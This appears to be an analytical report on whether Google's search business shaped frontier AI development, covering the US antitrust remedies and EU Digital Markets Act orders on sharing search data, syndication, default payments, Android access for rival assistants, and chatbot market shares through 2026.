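Google was also cautious about releasing products. It announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public when ChatGPT appeared. Chatbots made things up, and a wrong answer would damage trust in Google's search engine. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value, partly because of an error in an advertisement for Google's Bard chatbot. Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific writing, in November 2022, three days after releasing it.

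Caution explains Google's delay in releasing a chatbot better than it explains the quality of its models. In April 2022 Google published PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters and some of the best results of the time. In capability, Google was at the frontier before ChatGPT, but hardly anyone outside the company could use its models. Baidu is evidence against caution as a general explanation, since it moved early in 2023 and still fell behind.

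Timing probably mattered as well. Until about 2023 a newcomer could learn most of the leading labs' methods from their papers, and cheaper training runs left room for mistakes. A Google engineer argued in a memo that leaked in May 2023 that neither Google nor OpenAI had much protection from competitors. Vipra and Korinek disagreed, because the very best models cost so much to train. Both were partly right, since Moonshot, xAI and DeepSeek all started that year and came within a few months of the leaders, but none of them was at the frontier in November 2026. For Chinese firms the important date was October 2022, when the American chip restrictions began. Chips bought before then were worth more to DeepSeek than a search engine would have been.

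### What if Google had no search profits?

Without Google's control of search, frontier AI would probably still have been developed, perhaps some years later. AlexNet came from a university and was trained on two graphics cards. Researchers in Montreal introduced the attention mechanism that the transformer relies on in 2014, so somebody else might well have developed the transformer. Google would almost certainly not have been among the leaders, because it would have had no reason to build its clusters or design the TPU and could not have covered DeepMind's losses for years. Facebook might have bought DeepMind instead.

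Without Google's search profits, OpenAI might not have existed, since its founders started it to counter Google and some of its first researchers had gained their experience there. Those profits helped to produce Google's strongest competitors. They were close to necessary for Google to reach the frontier, but it's much less clear that they were necessary for frontier AI to be developed.

### What if websites had closed to outside crawlers in 2015?

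If most websites had let only the established search engines crawl them from 2015 on, Common Crawl, the source of most of GPT-3's text, would have collected little new material. GPT-3's corpus had about 500 billion tokens, and half a million books of 100,000 words each would have provided only about 65 billion. Wikipedia, public-domain works and open-source code would have added more, but OpenAI would have needed a great deal of money in 2019 to make up the difference.

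Millions of site owners kept the web open for reasons other than AI training. If they had closed it, OpenAI could have asked Microsoft for Bing's crawl, and after the 2019 investment Microsoft would have had good reason to agree. OpenAI would then have depended on a search company for text as well as computers. Anthropic would have had to find a similar partner, most likely Google. Google would have been in a far stronger position, with its full crawl and its scanned books. In that case, owning a search index, or being closely allied with a company that owned one, would have come closest to being necessary. The finding that models lose almost no general knowledge from today's opt-outs doesn't apply to a closed web, because it measures the loss of some websites while most remain open.

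### What if no cloud company had funded a lab?

If the cloud companies had still rented out chips at ordinary prices, OpenAI could have afforded GPT-3 in 2020. One outside estimate put its final training run below $5 million, well within what donors had given the lab. GPT-4 cost far more, and OpenAI would have needed another source of money to train it. Anthropic raised about $700 million from other sources in 2021 and 2022, before Google invested, mostly from companies linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That was enough to train the first version of Claude.

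Ordinary investors paid for most of xAI's early growth, but they did so after the release of ChatGPT, which ran on a model that OpenAI had trained with Microsoft's money and computers. Without ChatGPT, they would have had less reason to invest in another lab. OpenAI would most likely have sold itself to a big company or stayed small if it hadn't had Microsoft's support. Google would then have led for longer, and because it was slow to release its chatbots, the public might have gotten access to chatbots later.

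If the cloud companies had refused to rent them chips, the independent labs would have needed their own datacenters. DeepSeek and xAI show that this was possible, but DeepSeek was backed by a profitable hedge fund and xAI by the world's richest man. Of the three changes, losing cloud funding between 2019 and 2023 would probably have hurt the independent labs most, because they had no easy substitute for it then.

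### A small and connected sample

Only three firms passed the test. If the test date had been July, Google would have failed and four other firms would have passed. No statistical method can find a reliable rule in so few cases, particularly when the firms differ in country, law, leadership and luck.

The cases are also not independent. Google owns part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek listed the big technology investors in five leading labs, and Nvidia had invested in three of them. All the leading labs use the transformer, and nearly all train on chips from Nvidia or Google. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures both companies' chips.

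Anthropic and DeepSeek are only partial counterexamples, because both relied on other technology companies. Anthropic had no search engine, but its largest investors included Google, whose money came from search. DeepSeek had no big technology company among its owners, but it used Nvidia's chips and the transformer architecture, which Google developed. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models.

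## Court and regulatory orders on Google's search data

Google is the only leading AI developer with a major search engine, and a US court and the European Commission have each ordered it to share some of the data the engine has collected. Companies that make chatbots can apply under both orders, but neither order gives them Google's ranking software or its copy of the web.

### How Google paid to be the default

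The US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and 38 more states and territories filed a similar case two months later. US antitrust law allows a company to gain a monopoly by offering a better product, but Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids it to protect that monopoly by shutting competitors out. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had done this in two markets, general search and the text ads that appear with search results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025).

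The case centered on contracts that made Google the default search engine. Google paid Apple and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, to send searches to Google unless users chose another engine. Android phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to take a bundle that included Google Search and Chrome. Google also shared advertising revenue with phone makers and wireless carriers on terms that discouraged them from installing a competing search engine. Some of the contracts didn't explicitly require exclusivity, but the judge found that they had the same effect.

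In 2021 Google paid its partners more than $26 billion to make its search engine the default, according to Judge Amit Mehta. That was about 18 percent of the $146 billion it earned from search advertising that year. The contracts covered the places where people enter about half of all American queries. Another 20 percent came through copies of Chrome that people had installed themselves, where Google is also the default. About 30 percent of queries remained open to competitors.

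Google argued that it had won its position fairly. It pointed out that the plaintiffs had not found any phone maker, carrier or browser company that wanted a different default, and that it was dominant before the period in question. Mehta agreed that Google had the best search engine and that Microsoft had hurt itself by being late to mobile phones. But he found that the contracts had helped maintain the monopoly. They denied competitors the queries they needed to improve, and they discouraged investment in search.

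### The legal tests and the refusal to sell Chrome

An American court that finds an illegal monopoly must reopen the market, keep the company from repeating the violation, and take away the advantages it gained by breaking the law, known as the "fruits" of the violation. Judge Amit Mehta counted Google's decade without serious competition, its extra queries and user data, and its extra revenue as fruits.

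Google wanted Judge Amit Mehta to calculate how much of its data and revenue came from the illegal contracts. He answered that no earlier case required this. An exact figure would also have been nearly impossible to produce, because it depends on how many people would have chosen Google without the contracts.

To get an order that changes how a company behaves, such as an order to share data, the plaintiffs had to show that it fit the violation and was a reasonable way to undo its effects. Under a 2001 appeals court ruling in the government's case against Microsoft, a break-up requires clearer evidence that the illegal conduct played a significant part in maintaining the monopoly.

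The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell Chrome but did not meet this stricter test. Mehta saw ample evidence that lawful causes, including the quality of Google's results and its investment in engineers, had also kept it dominant. Google's use of Chrome to promote its search engine was not among the illegal acts, and the plaintiffs had not shown that milder remedies would fail. He also thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", since Chrome relies on Google's systems for sign-in, storage and security. The Congressional Research Service adds that most Chrome users live outside the United States, while the case concerned only the American market.

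The plaintiffs also asked for a possible sale of Android, Google's phone operating system, if competition had not improved after five years. Mehta refused for similar reasons.

The stricter test creates a problem in markets with a feedback loop. If illegal contracts bring a company more data, and the data improve its product, the better product later counts as a lawful reason for its success. Mehta acknowledged that Google's good qualities could in some sense be a result of the contracts. He still held that he had to separate the two causes of Google's success, and the evidence did not let him do so clearly enough to justify a sale.

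### Payments and contracts

The payment ban was a closer decision than the sale of Chrome. Mehta wrote that there were sound reasons to stop Google from paying for default placement, but he expected a ban to hurt the companies that receive the money. Apple might develop fewer new features, phones might become more expensive, and small browser companies might struggle. Google might gain in the short run, because most partners would keep it as the default for free. He estimated that Google would save tens of billions of dollars by not having to pay Apple.

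The rise of AI also influenced Mehta. At the 2023 trial, Microsoft's chief executive had called internet search the biggest "no fly zone" for venture investors. By 2025, AI companies that might compete with Google were raising hundreds of billions of dollars, so Mehta hoped they could outbid Google for default placement if they had a better product. He said he would reconsider a ban on paying for default placement if competition did not recover.

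Google can therefore keep paying for default placement, but under more restrictions. Its default contracts must end after one year. Google had proposed longer contracts that a partner could leave each year, but the judge wanted partners to negotiate afresh and competitors to know when they could bid. Google also can't require a phone maker to install Search, Chrome or Gemini in order to get its app store or Google Maps. It had asked to keep the right to tie Maps to Gemini, according to the December 2025 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Apple must be free to choose a different default for each device, and for Safari and Siri separately.

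These rules allow defaults to change, but Google can still outbid its rivals because it earns more from each search. Mehta admitted that this could weaken his other remedies.

Judge Amit Mehta refused to require screens that ask people to choose a search engine. The EU has required them on Android phones since 2020, and Google has lost little of its market share there. That fits the small effect that Allcott and colleagues estimated for a choice screen in Chrome.

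### Data about pages and clicks

Only a "qualified competitor" can receive Google's data. To qualify, a company must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete with Google in search or search advertising. The Justice Department and the states decide who qualifies, with advice from a Technical Committee of independent experts, and they check again every year. Google asked for the annual check because a company might claim it wanted to compete, collect the data and then use it for something else. The judge agreed, adding that Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI would have no trouble renewing.

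Each qualified competitor gets one snapshot of part of Google's index. For every page, Google must supply:

- an identifying number, with a note of any duplicates
- the web address
- the dates when it first saw the page and last crawled it
- a spam score
- a marker for the type of device

The plaintiffs had asked for regular updates and for more of the information that Google attaches to each page. Mehta left out whatever was mainly the product of Google's engineering, and he thought repeated releases would go further than needed to repair the harm. The list resembles one that Google used to supply to Yahoo Japan. Google may charge only what it costs to provide the data.

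A snapshot of Google's index goes out of date, but it should be most useful for the part that is hardest to build, the obscure pages that answer rare questions. Those pages may be years old and may stay where they are for years more, while new pages on popular sites are easy to find by following links. Google's lawyer told the court that a single release would "reveal what Google thinks is important and relevant".

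Google must release its click-and-query data at least twice, because these data lose value quickly. One set comes from Glue, a log of each query, the results Google showed and what the user did next. The other is a sample of 70 days of search logs used to train RankEmbed, the neural network that helps Google with rare queries. Google does not have to release the human raters' scores or the model itself.

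Google's economist, Kevin Murphy, warned that sharing data would give Google less reason to improve its search engine, because competitors would get some of the benefit. The plaintiffs' economist, Tasneem Chipty, replied that Google would have to work harder to stay ahead of stronger competitors. Mehta took the objection seriously but decided that Google could not risk neglecting search during an AI race. Releasing only raw user data also limited the problem, since competitors get none of Google's algorithms.

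Judge Mehta left most of the excluded data out of his order because Google had not gained it through its unlawful contracts. Those contracts brought Google queries and clicks, so it must share some of that data, but it does not have to share the Knowledge Graph. Nor does it have to share Gemini's training data, because there was a lack of evidence that search data had helped Gemini.

The judge refused to include advertising data because the plaintiffs defined it so broadly that he could not tell what Google would have to hand over, and because they had too little evidence that it would help competitors sell search ads. Google does have to disclose important changes to its ad auctions, which it had previously adjusted in ways that raised prices without advertisers noticing.

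The data come with a licence that bars a company from selling them or passing them on without permission. The company must use them for a search engine, search text ads or an AI product that answers general questions. The plaintiffs feared that these terms would prevent companies from using the data to improve their algorithms, but the judge said they would not. OpenAI could therefore probably use the data to train the software that finds pages for ChatGPT. The wording may also let a lab train a language model on the data, though Google saw little point in doing so itself.

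### Google's results for rent

Google must also let qualified competitors show its search results, a common industry arrangement called syndication that many small search engines rely on. Google turned OpenAI away in 2024, but it can no longer refuse a qualified competitor. Mehta reasoned that people who get poor results from a new search engine may never come back, so a newcomer needs good results from the start. Google must supply text ads as well, which gives the newcomer some income.

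In the first year, a company can get Google's results for at most 40 percent of its queries. The limit will then fall, but the judge put off deciding how fast until he had the Technical Committee's advice. He reached 40 percent by doubling the 20 percent of queries that a newcomer's own index can't answer, because nobody could say exactly which queries were rare. The limit could still be tight for a chatbot, which may get a larger share of rare queries than a search engine does.

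The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell its results at marginal cost, the small extra cost of answering one more query. Brave, a Google competitor that sells results from its own index, objected that it could not match that price and that the remedy would damage one of the few independent indexes. It also expected many companies to put their own names on Google's results. Judge Mehta agreed and instead required Google to give qualified competitors prices no worse than those it offers its other syndication customers.

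Competitors may present the results as they like, but may not scrape them, resell them or use them to train language models. Google wanted to keep its usual restrictions, such as forbidding customers to reorder results and requiring a "Powered by Google" label, but OpenAI had testified that it did not want to copy Google's list of links.

The judgment doesn't require Google to syndicate FastSearch, which supplies pages to Gemini. This omission matters more to AI companies than to search engines. Mehta thought FastSearch would do little for a search engine. Google sells grounding based on FastSearch through Vertex AI, but the plaintiffs never asked Mehta to bar Google from refusing to sell to competitors there. A chatbot maker can pay for Google's ordinary results but has no right under the judgment to FastSearch, which Google designed for chatbots.

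Each syndication licence lasts five years, even if a company signs it late in the judgment's six-year term. The judgment took effect in February 2026, so the last licences could run until early 2037.

### The appeals

The judge gave the plaintiffs and the Technical Committee 60 days from the start to write a model syndication contract and six months to write a model contract for the data. The parties were still arguing about the details in autumn 2026. Google complained to the trial court that the enforcers were demanding more than the judge had intended, Law360 reported in *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

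Both sides have also appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Google wants the court to overturn the 2024 ruling. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its argument that "competition on the merits", meaning winning customers with a better product, "never violates the antitrust laws". Mehta found that Google had a better product, so Google's best hope is to persuade the appeals court that the contracts made little difference.

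The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the ruling but reverse the decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Mehta made a similar point when he refused to ban these payments, so the question for the appeals court is mostly whether he gave too much weight to the harm a ban would do to Google's partners.

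The two sides jointly asked the D.C. Circuit for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. That court took four months after its hearing to decide Microsoft's appeal in 2001, so a ruling before the spring of 2027 is unlikely. If Google wins on the main question, it will no longer have to share anything, but competitors will keep what they have learned from data it has already handed over. If the enforcers win on payments, the case will probably return to Judge Mehta for a new decision.

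### Google's advertising technology

In September 2026 another judge refused to break up Google's advertising technology business, which makes the software websites use to sell advertising space and runs an exchange where advertisers bid for it. Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, had ruled in 2025 that Google held illegal monopolies in parts of this market, and the Justice Department wanted the company to sell the exchange. She ordered Google to open up its technology instead. The department welcomed the order but did not rule out an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

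American antitrust agencies have tried three times to break up a large technology company and failed each time, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. They sought to break up Google's ad tech business and to separate Chrome from Google, and the Federal Trade Commission sued to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

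The advertising decision matters little for frontier AI. Google makes most of its advertising money from its own search pages, and selling its ad exchange would have left it with the same search index, click data and datacenters.

### The European order

The EU reached a similar result without having to prove that Google broke the law. Its Digital Markets Act regulates gatekeepers, the large platforms through which businesses reach their customers. A gatekeeper that runs a search engine must share its ranking, query, click and view data with competing engines, on fair terms and in anonymous form. Google has had to comply since March 2024.

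By the time of the Commission's decision, only one company had a licence under Google's first offer, and it had bought a small sample. Customers received data that were four and a half months old on average. PPC Land, a marketing news site that reviewed the Commission's reasoning, reports that one quarter's data cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the customer's revenue.

On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified that Google must provide data on what people searched for, which results they saw and in what order, and what they did next. Google can deliver the data no sooner than a week after the search, and each company can receive them for up to five years. Google may charge for the cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a limited return on that spending. It can ask for an additional margin in exceptional cases, for example if the customer runs a search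 engine as large as a gatekeeper's.

Google must start sharing search data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), which also announces a separate order to open Android to competing AI assistants. The decision carries no fine because it explains what the law requires rather than punishing a breach.

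Google argued that chatbots should not qualify. It classed them as virtual assistants and said they could not handle queries in which a person types a website's name to reach it. The Commission answered that chatbots can provide links to those websites, and that the part of a chatbot that searches the web works like any other search engine. It also believes that Google's search data have made Google's chatbots better than their competitors at finding web pages.

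Companies may use the data only to improve their search services. They can use it to train software that ranks pages or fetches them for a chatbot, but the European Commission forbids using it to train general-purpose AI models, build advertising profiles or systematically copy Google's results. To qualify, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. An independent auditor must approve its safeguards before it gets the full data, and again every year.

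### Rare queries and privacy

The rarest queries are the most useful data for a small search engine and also the most likely to identify someone. A query that only one person has typed may mention a name, an address or an illness. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with a number in place of each user's name. Reporters at *The New York Times* identified a woman in Georgia from the searches listed under her number.

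Google's first offer included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the past 13 months. This rule and a second one, which hid results that few people had seen, removed 30 to 40 percent of all searches and 90 to 100 percent of distinct queries. The remaining queries were mostly common ones, for which competitors already had data.

The Commission's method has three main steps. Google first removes names, account details and exact times, and breaks the link between different searches by the same person. That link was the weakness in AOL's data. Google then drops queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms such as full names, passwords or street addresses. Finally, it makes the remaining details vaguer, so that at least 1,000 users share the same combination of location, device type and language. For 95 percent of users, at least 29,000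 people share the same combination.

The Commission's rule can keep queries that Google's rule would remove. If one person in Lyon asks whether hedgehogs can eat cold porridge, Google's rule removes the query because fewer than 30 people have typed it. The Commission's rule can keep it because its words are common and thousands of people in the area use the same language and type of phone. The data will still miss some rare queries, probably including many about little-known people and places, as well as very long queries, which are closest to what people ask chatbots.

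Google says the Commission's approach is unsafe. In April 2026 it told Politico that its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries in the proposed dataset, including some about pregnancy, to named people. The team tested a draft of the measures, which the Commission later revised. In June, Google proposed taking 60 days to develop a better method, followed by 30 days of independent testing. The Commission refused because the law gave it six months to decide. That deadline was also one reason it had not tested the final version for longer.

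Google has an interest in making the data useless to competitors, but it also has reason to fear a leak of its users' searches. The Commission found that Google had contacted more than 60 outside parties during the public consultation, that at least 30 of them took part, and that Google had paid several respondents to do so. This did not help Google's case, but it does not show that the security team's result was wrong. An independent attempt to identify people in the final dataset would be better evidence than either side's assurances. The Commission can reopen the decision if such a test identifies anyone, and it will review the measures every two years regardless.

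The United States still has to solve the same problem of protecting users' privacy while keeping the data useful. Judge Mehta ordered Google to remove personal details before sharing click data and left much of the method to the Technical Committee. If the committee adopted a rule like Google's 30-user threshold, the data would probably lose most of its value for rare queries, which were the main reason for ordering its release.

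### The two orders compared

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Why Google must share | It broke antitrust law | It is a gatekeeper |
| Who can apply | Companies with a plan to compete in search or search ads | Search engines, and chatbots that search, with enough EU users |
| Data about pages | One snapshot of addresses, crawl dates and spam scores | Addresses of pages that appeared in results |
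| Click data | At least two releases | Continuing, at least a week old |
| Google's own search results | Five years, for up to 40% of queries in the first year | Not included |
| Ban on training AI models | Covers the search results that Google supplies | Covers general-purpose models |
| Price | Cost for the index data, the usual market price for results | Cost plus a limited return |
| Position in December 2026 | In force, with both sides appealing | Sharing due to start in January 2027 |

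The American order does more for a company just starting to build a search engine, because the company can show Google's results while it develops its own engine. The European order suits a company that already has an engine and wants to keep improving it with fresh data. Small companies may find the European audits expensive, even though the data will cost less than before.

The rules also treat the leading AI labs differently from one another. OpenAI has offered web search in ChatGPT since late 2024, so it has just passed the European two-year mark. Anthropic added web search to Claude in 2025 and is too old to count as a new company. On a strict reading, it would have to wait until 2027, although its model is better than those of most companies that already qualify.

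## Whether dominance in search carries over to AI

The American and European data orders may help Google's competitors build better products, but those companies still have to get people to use them. Google can put its AI on phones and in browsers that billions of people already have, and some critics think this will let it repeat in AI what it did in search. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) describes a brief that the group, which campaigns against monopolies, filed with the appeals court in August. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

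1. Google controls the main access points, the places where people start a search or a request, such as a browser's address bar or a phone's home button.
2. Most people keep whatever product is already there.
3. Google can build Gemini into its own products and outbid competitors for placement on other companies' devices.
4. Google will therefore win in AI, whoever builds the better model.

"Win" here means having the most users. A company with more users may not have the best model, but it can more easily pay for one. Vipra and Korinek explain this by economies of scale. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, and they assumed that serving one more person costs little. A model that costs $2 billion to develop costs $20 per user with 100 million users and $2 per user with a billion. Long coding tasks have since made some customers expensive to serve, but training costs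 have also grown.

### Access points

Google's default contracts and the copies of Chrome that people installed themselves together account for about 70 percent of American search queries. ChatGPT became popular anyway, mostly because people visited its website or downloaded its app. Sensor Tower's market-research report *State of AI 2026* (2026) says the app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, after three years, faster than TikTok, YouTube or Instagram. Claude also grew, and nearly three-quarters of its traffic came straight to the site, according to estimates from the web-traffic firm Similarweb cited in Rijo (2026), *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*.

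This objection is good for chatbots, since anyone with a question can open an app, but weaker for an assistant that acts on the user's behalf. To turn a shopping list into a supermarket order, an assistant has to read one app and operate another, and the company that makes the phone's operating system decides whether it can. About 60 percent of European mobile users have Android devices. The European Commission considers Gemini "uniquely placed to become the leading AI offering on mobile devices".

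Google can also give people AI answers without asking them to install anything. AI Mode, the chatbot-like tab in Google Search, has more than a billion monthly users of its own, according to *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026).

Google still handles far more queries than ChatGPT, but the size of the gap depends on what counts as a search. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* compares Google's 14 to 16 billion searches a day with 38 million ChatGPT prompts that resembled searches, a ratio of about 400 to one. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day in total, and counting all of them lowers the ratio to about six to one.

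### Defaults

Microsoft's experience suggests that being the default can't make a product succeed if people prefer another. Its Edge browser comes with Windows and uses Bing unless the user changes it, and Bing has included a chatbot since early 2023. Yet *The big winners and losers in U.S. website traffic* (Jarboe, 2026) reports that Bing's American traffic fell by 50 percent over the past year while ChatGPT's rose by 48 percent. In the field experiment on default search engines, few people switched when they simply had to choose, which suggests that preference matters as well as inertia.

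Santesteban, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, argues that defaults may matter more in AI than they did in search. On this argument, a good AI answer needs both a good model and a good search system to supply it with pages. Google has serious competition in models but is still well ahead in search. A default also gives Google more information than it used to. In ordinary search, Google learned mainly from which link a person clicked. When an AI answers, the follow-up questions and perhaps a purchase happen in the same session, so Google can learn whether the answer was useful.

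It is not clear how much these sessions improve the answers. OpenAI had many more conversations than its competitors in 2025 without having clearly better models. Santesteban, who has consulted for an opponent of Google in search and advertising technology, treats this as something to test and proposes four questions for the court:

- When a default changes, how much use moves with it, and does the change last?
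- Do AI answers in search draw people away from chatbots, or only from other search engines?
- Does Google pay more for defaults than an independent competitor could afford?
- Does extra use make Google's answers measurably better?

Defaults are likely to have the most effect on people who haven't yet chosen an assistant. Someone who pays for ChatGPT will install it on a new phone, but someone who has never used a chatbot may try the one that opens when they hold down the home button.

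### Bundling and bidding

Google remains free to include and promote Gemini in its own products in the United States, such as Chrome, Gmail and Search. The plaintiffs wanted to stop Google from favouring its own services, but Mehta saw no legal or factual basis for that.

On other companies' devices, Google has to compete for placement. Mehta hoped that the AI companies had enough money to compete for it too. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, which would cover Google's payments to all its partners, at their 2021 level, for more than four years, but OpenAI needs most of that money for computing.

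Cooper, Scott Morton and Jacobson argue in a 2026 article that a monopolist can pay more than any rival for distribution, however much the rival has raised. Suppose Google makes $10 billion a year from a phone maker's customers while it has them to itself. If a competitor bought the default position, competition would reduce the total profit, leaving Google with $5 billion and the competitor with $3 billion. The competitor would therefore pay at most $3 billion for the default, while Google would pay up to $5 billion to keep it. Google would outbid the competitor even if their products were equally good.

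Google has a similar reason to bid high for Gemini's placement on phones, though it isn't a monopolist in chatbots. When someone asks ChatGPT about a product instead of searching Google, Google loses a chance to show search ads. The placement may therefore be worth more to Google than what the app itself earns.

Phone makers don't always choose the highest bidder, because they also have to sell phones. Eddy Cue of Apple told the court that "we have to pick what's best for our customers". Money should matter most when the competing products are about equally good, as the best AI models now are.

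Tech Policy Press offers the search engine Neeva as a warning. Neeva built its product on AI, could not get enough distribution and left the market. But Neeva competed with Google in ordinary search, where people already had a product they liked, while ChatGPT offered them something new.

### Chatbot shares since 2024

When Judge Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025, he had little evidence that Google's dominance in search had carried over to AI. OpenAI had estimated the previous December that ChatGPT accounted for about 85 percent of American chatbot use and Gemini for 7 percent. Many well-funded new companies had also entered the market, which changed the case. *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (Lima-Strong, 2025) found that Mehta's 286-page ruling of 2024 mentioned ChatGPT only twice, while CNBC counted 28 mentions in the remedies opinion.

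Gemini has grown a great deal since then. The May figures below come from Sensor Tower, via Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026), and the October figures come from Similarweb, via 林.

| Estimate | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in the United States, December 2024 | 85% | 7% | 3% |
| Monthly users worldwide, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
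| Visits to AI websites worldwide, October 2026 | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% |

The American Economic Liberties Project says Gemini's share quadrupled, from 7 percent to nearly 30 percent. The higher figure is close to worldwide estimates for May 2026, but the 7 percent covers only the United States. Similarweb's figures, which use one method throughout, show a smaller rise, from 13.6 percent of worldwide visits in October 2025 to 24.2 percent a year later.

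Claude's share of visits rose from 2.3 to 11.5 percent in the same year, a gain of 9.2 points compared with Gemini's 10.6, although Anthropic has no phone, browser or search engine. Gemini's share peaked at about 27.8 percent around May and then slipped. Over the summer, Google's best models fell behind those of several competitors, so users may have been responding to quality. DeepSeek is another counterexample, as Sensor Tower reports that DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini accounted for nearly 90 percent of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026.

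These figures probably understate Google's position. Similarweb counts visits to websites, so it misses people who use Gemini through an Android app, and neither the Gemini app's user numbers nor its website traffic includes AI Mode or the Gemini features in Gmail. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) announced that milestone on 11 August, and SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) gives the October 2025 figure as 650 million.

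The companies' own numbers are hard to compare because Google counts anyone who opens Gemini once in a month, while OpenAI reports weekly users of ChatGPT, which it said numbered a billion in July. Sensor Tower counted 662 million Gemini users at the end of May, far below the 900 million Google was claiming at about that time.

On this evidence, Google's distribution has probably helped Gemini grow, but it has not let Google win regardless of quality. Twenty months after the 2025 hearing began, the leading chatbot still belonged to a company without a search engine, as did the fastest-growing one.

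### Deals to put assistants on phones

The American judgment limits how Google can pay to spread Gemini. Google can't pay a phone maker to install Gemini on condition that the phone maker also installs Search, or the reverse. It can't forbid a partner to carry a competing assistant, and it can't tie payments to keeping the Gemini app in place for more than a year. The rules also cover any successor to Gemini, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

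Google still pays for placement. By 2025 it had agreements with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo to distribute or promote Gemini. The American Economic Liberties Project says Google has paid Samsung "enormous sums" to make Gemini the default assistant on Galaxy phones.

Competitors have made deals too, though not always for the best positions. Motorola agreed to install Perplexity's app on new phones, but not on the home screen, and owners can't open it with a spoken phrase. Motorola also made a deal with Microsoft for Copilot. OpenAI's partners included Apple, T-Mobile, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. These deals show that phone makers were willing to work with several AI companies at once, but not how many people used an app because it came with the phone.

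Apple is the most valuable partner, and it has made deals with both OpenAI and Google. The American Economic Liberties Project puts the price Apple pays Google for the January 2026 Gemini deal at $1 billion. In search, by contrast, Google pays Apple an estimated $20 billion a year.

The campaigners argue that Google's search payments in effect subsidise Apple's use of Gemini. This is possible, since the same two companies negotiate both contracts. But Google was paying Apple for search long before Apple needed a language model, and if Google had simply been buying default placement for Gemini, it would probably have paid for that too. The deal may also do little for the Gemini app, because Apple's customers will be talking to Siri. The judgment bars Google from linking payments for one app to the placement of another, but a model that works behind Siri may not count as an app.

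### Opening Android to other assistants

On the same day in July 2026 that it settled how Google must share search data, the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to competing AI assistants, free of charge. They fall into four groups:

- Starting the assistant: holding down the home button, or saying a phrase like "Hey Google", even when the screen is off.
- Knowing the context: reading what is on the screen, data that other apps store on the phone, and input from the microphone and camera.
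- Taking action: sending a message through another app, changing the phone's settings, or working through an app's screens in the background.
- Using the phone's resources: running small AI models on the device and continuing a task while the user does something else.

These features matter because an assistant that lacks one of them may not be able to finish a task. ChatGPT could plan a restaurant order but still have to leave the user to place it in the delivery app, while Gemini places the order itself. Under the decision, a rival can get this access without being the phone's default assistant, and Google must share any improvement to the 11 features as soon as its own services have it.

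Google has until August 2027 to comply with the decision, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake phrases at once. Gemini will keep its advantage until then. Phone makers may still sell the default position, so the decision gives competitors equal tools but does not stop Google from paying to make Gemini the default assistant.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, objects that the Commission left Google too much control. Google may require certification before an assistant can use five of the features, including the ones that read data from other apps and operate those apps. These are among the most useful to a competitor. Google will write the detailed criteria and approve any outside certifier, and it can suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. One criterion is that an assistant be "adequately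 hardened against key agentic risks", which is hard for a regulator to check. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission refused to let the company choose who could benefit.

Some screening is reasonable, because a badly made assistant with access to someone's messages and banking app could do a lot of damage. But Google does the screening and also makes the leading competitor. The Commission has tried to limit this conflict of interest by requiring independent certifiers alongside Google and a decision on each application within four weeks. Google must publish its draft terms by February 2027.

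### Breaking up Google or banning its payments

Antitrust lawyers and economists who accept most of the carry-over argument want to remove the cause, because they think dominance in one market gives a company the means to take the next and rules about its conduct leave those means in place. The American Economic Liberties Project wants the appeals court to ban default payments for both search and AI products and to make Google sell Chrome. Public Knowledge's *Google Search Remedies* also supports selling Android and banning default agreements altogether. The Sling, an antitrust blog, argues that Judge Mehta gambled on AI startups to restore competition after finding that Google's payments were illegal.

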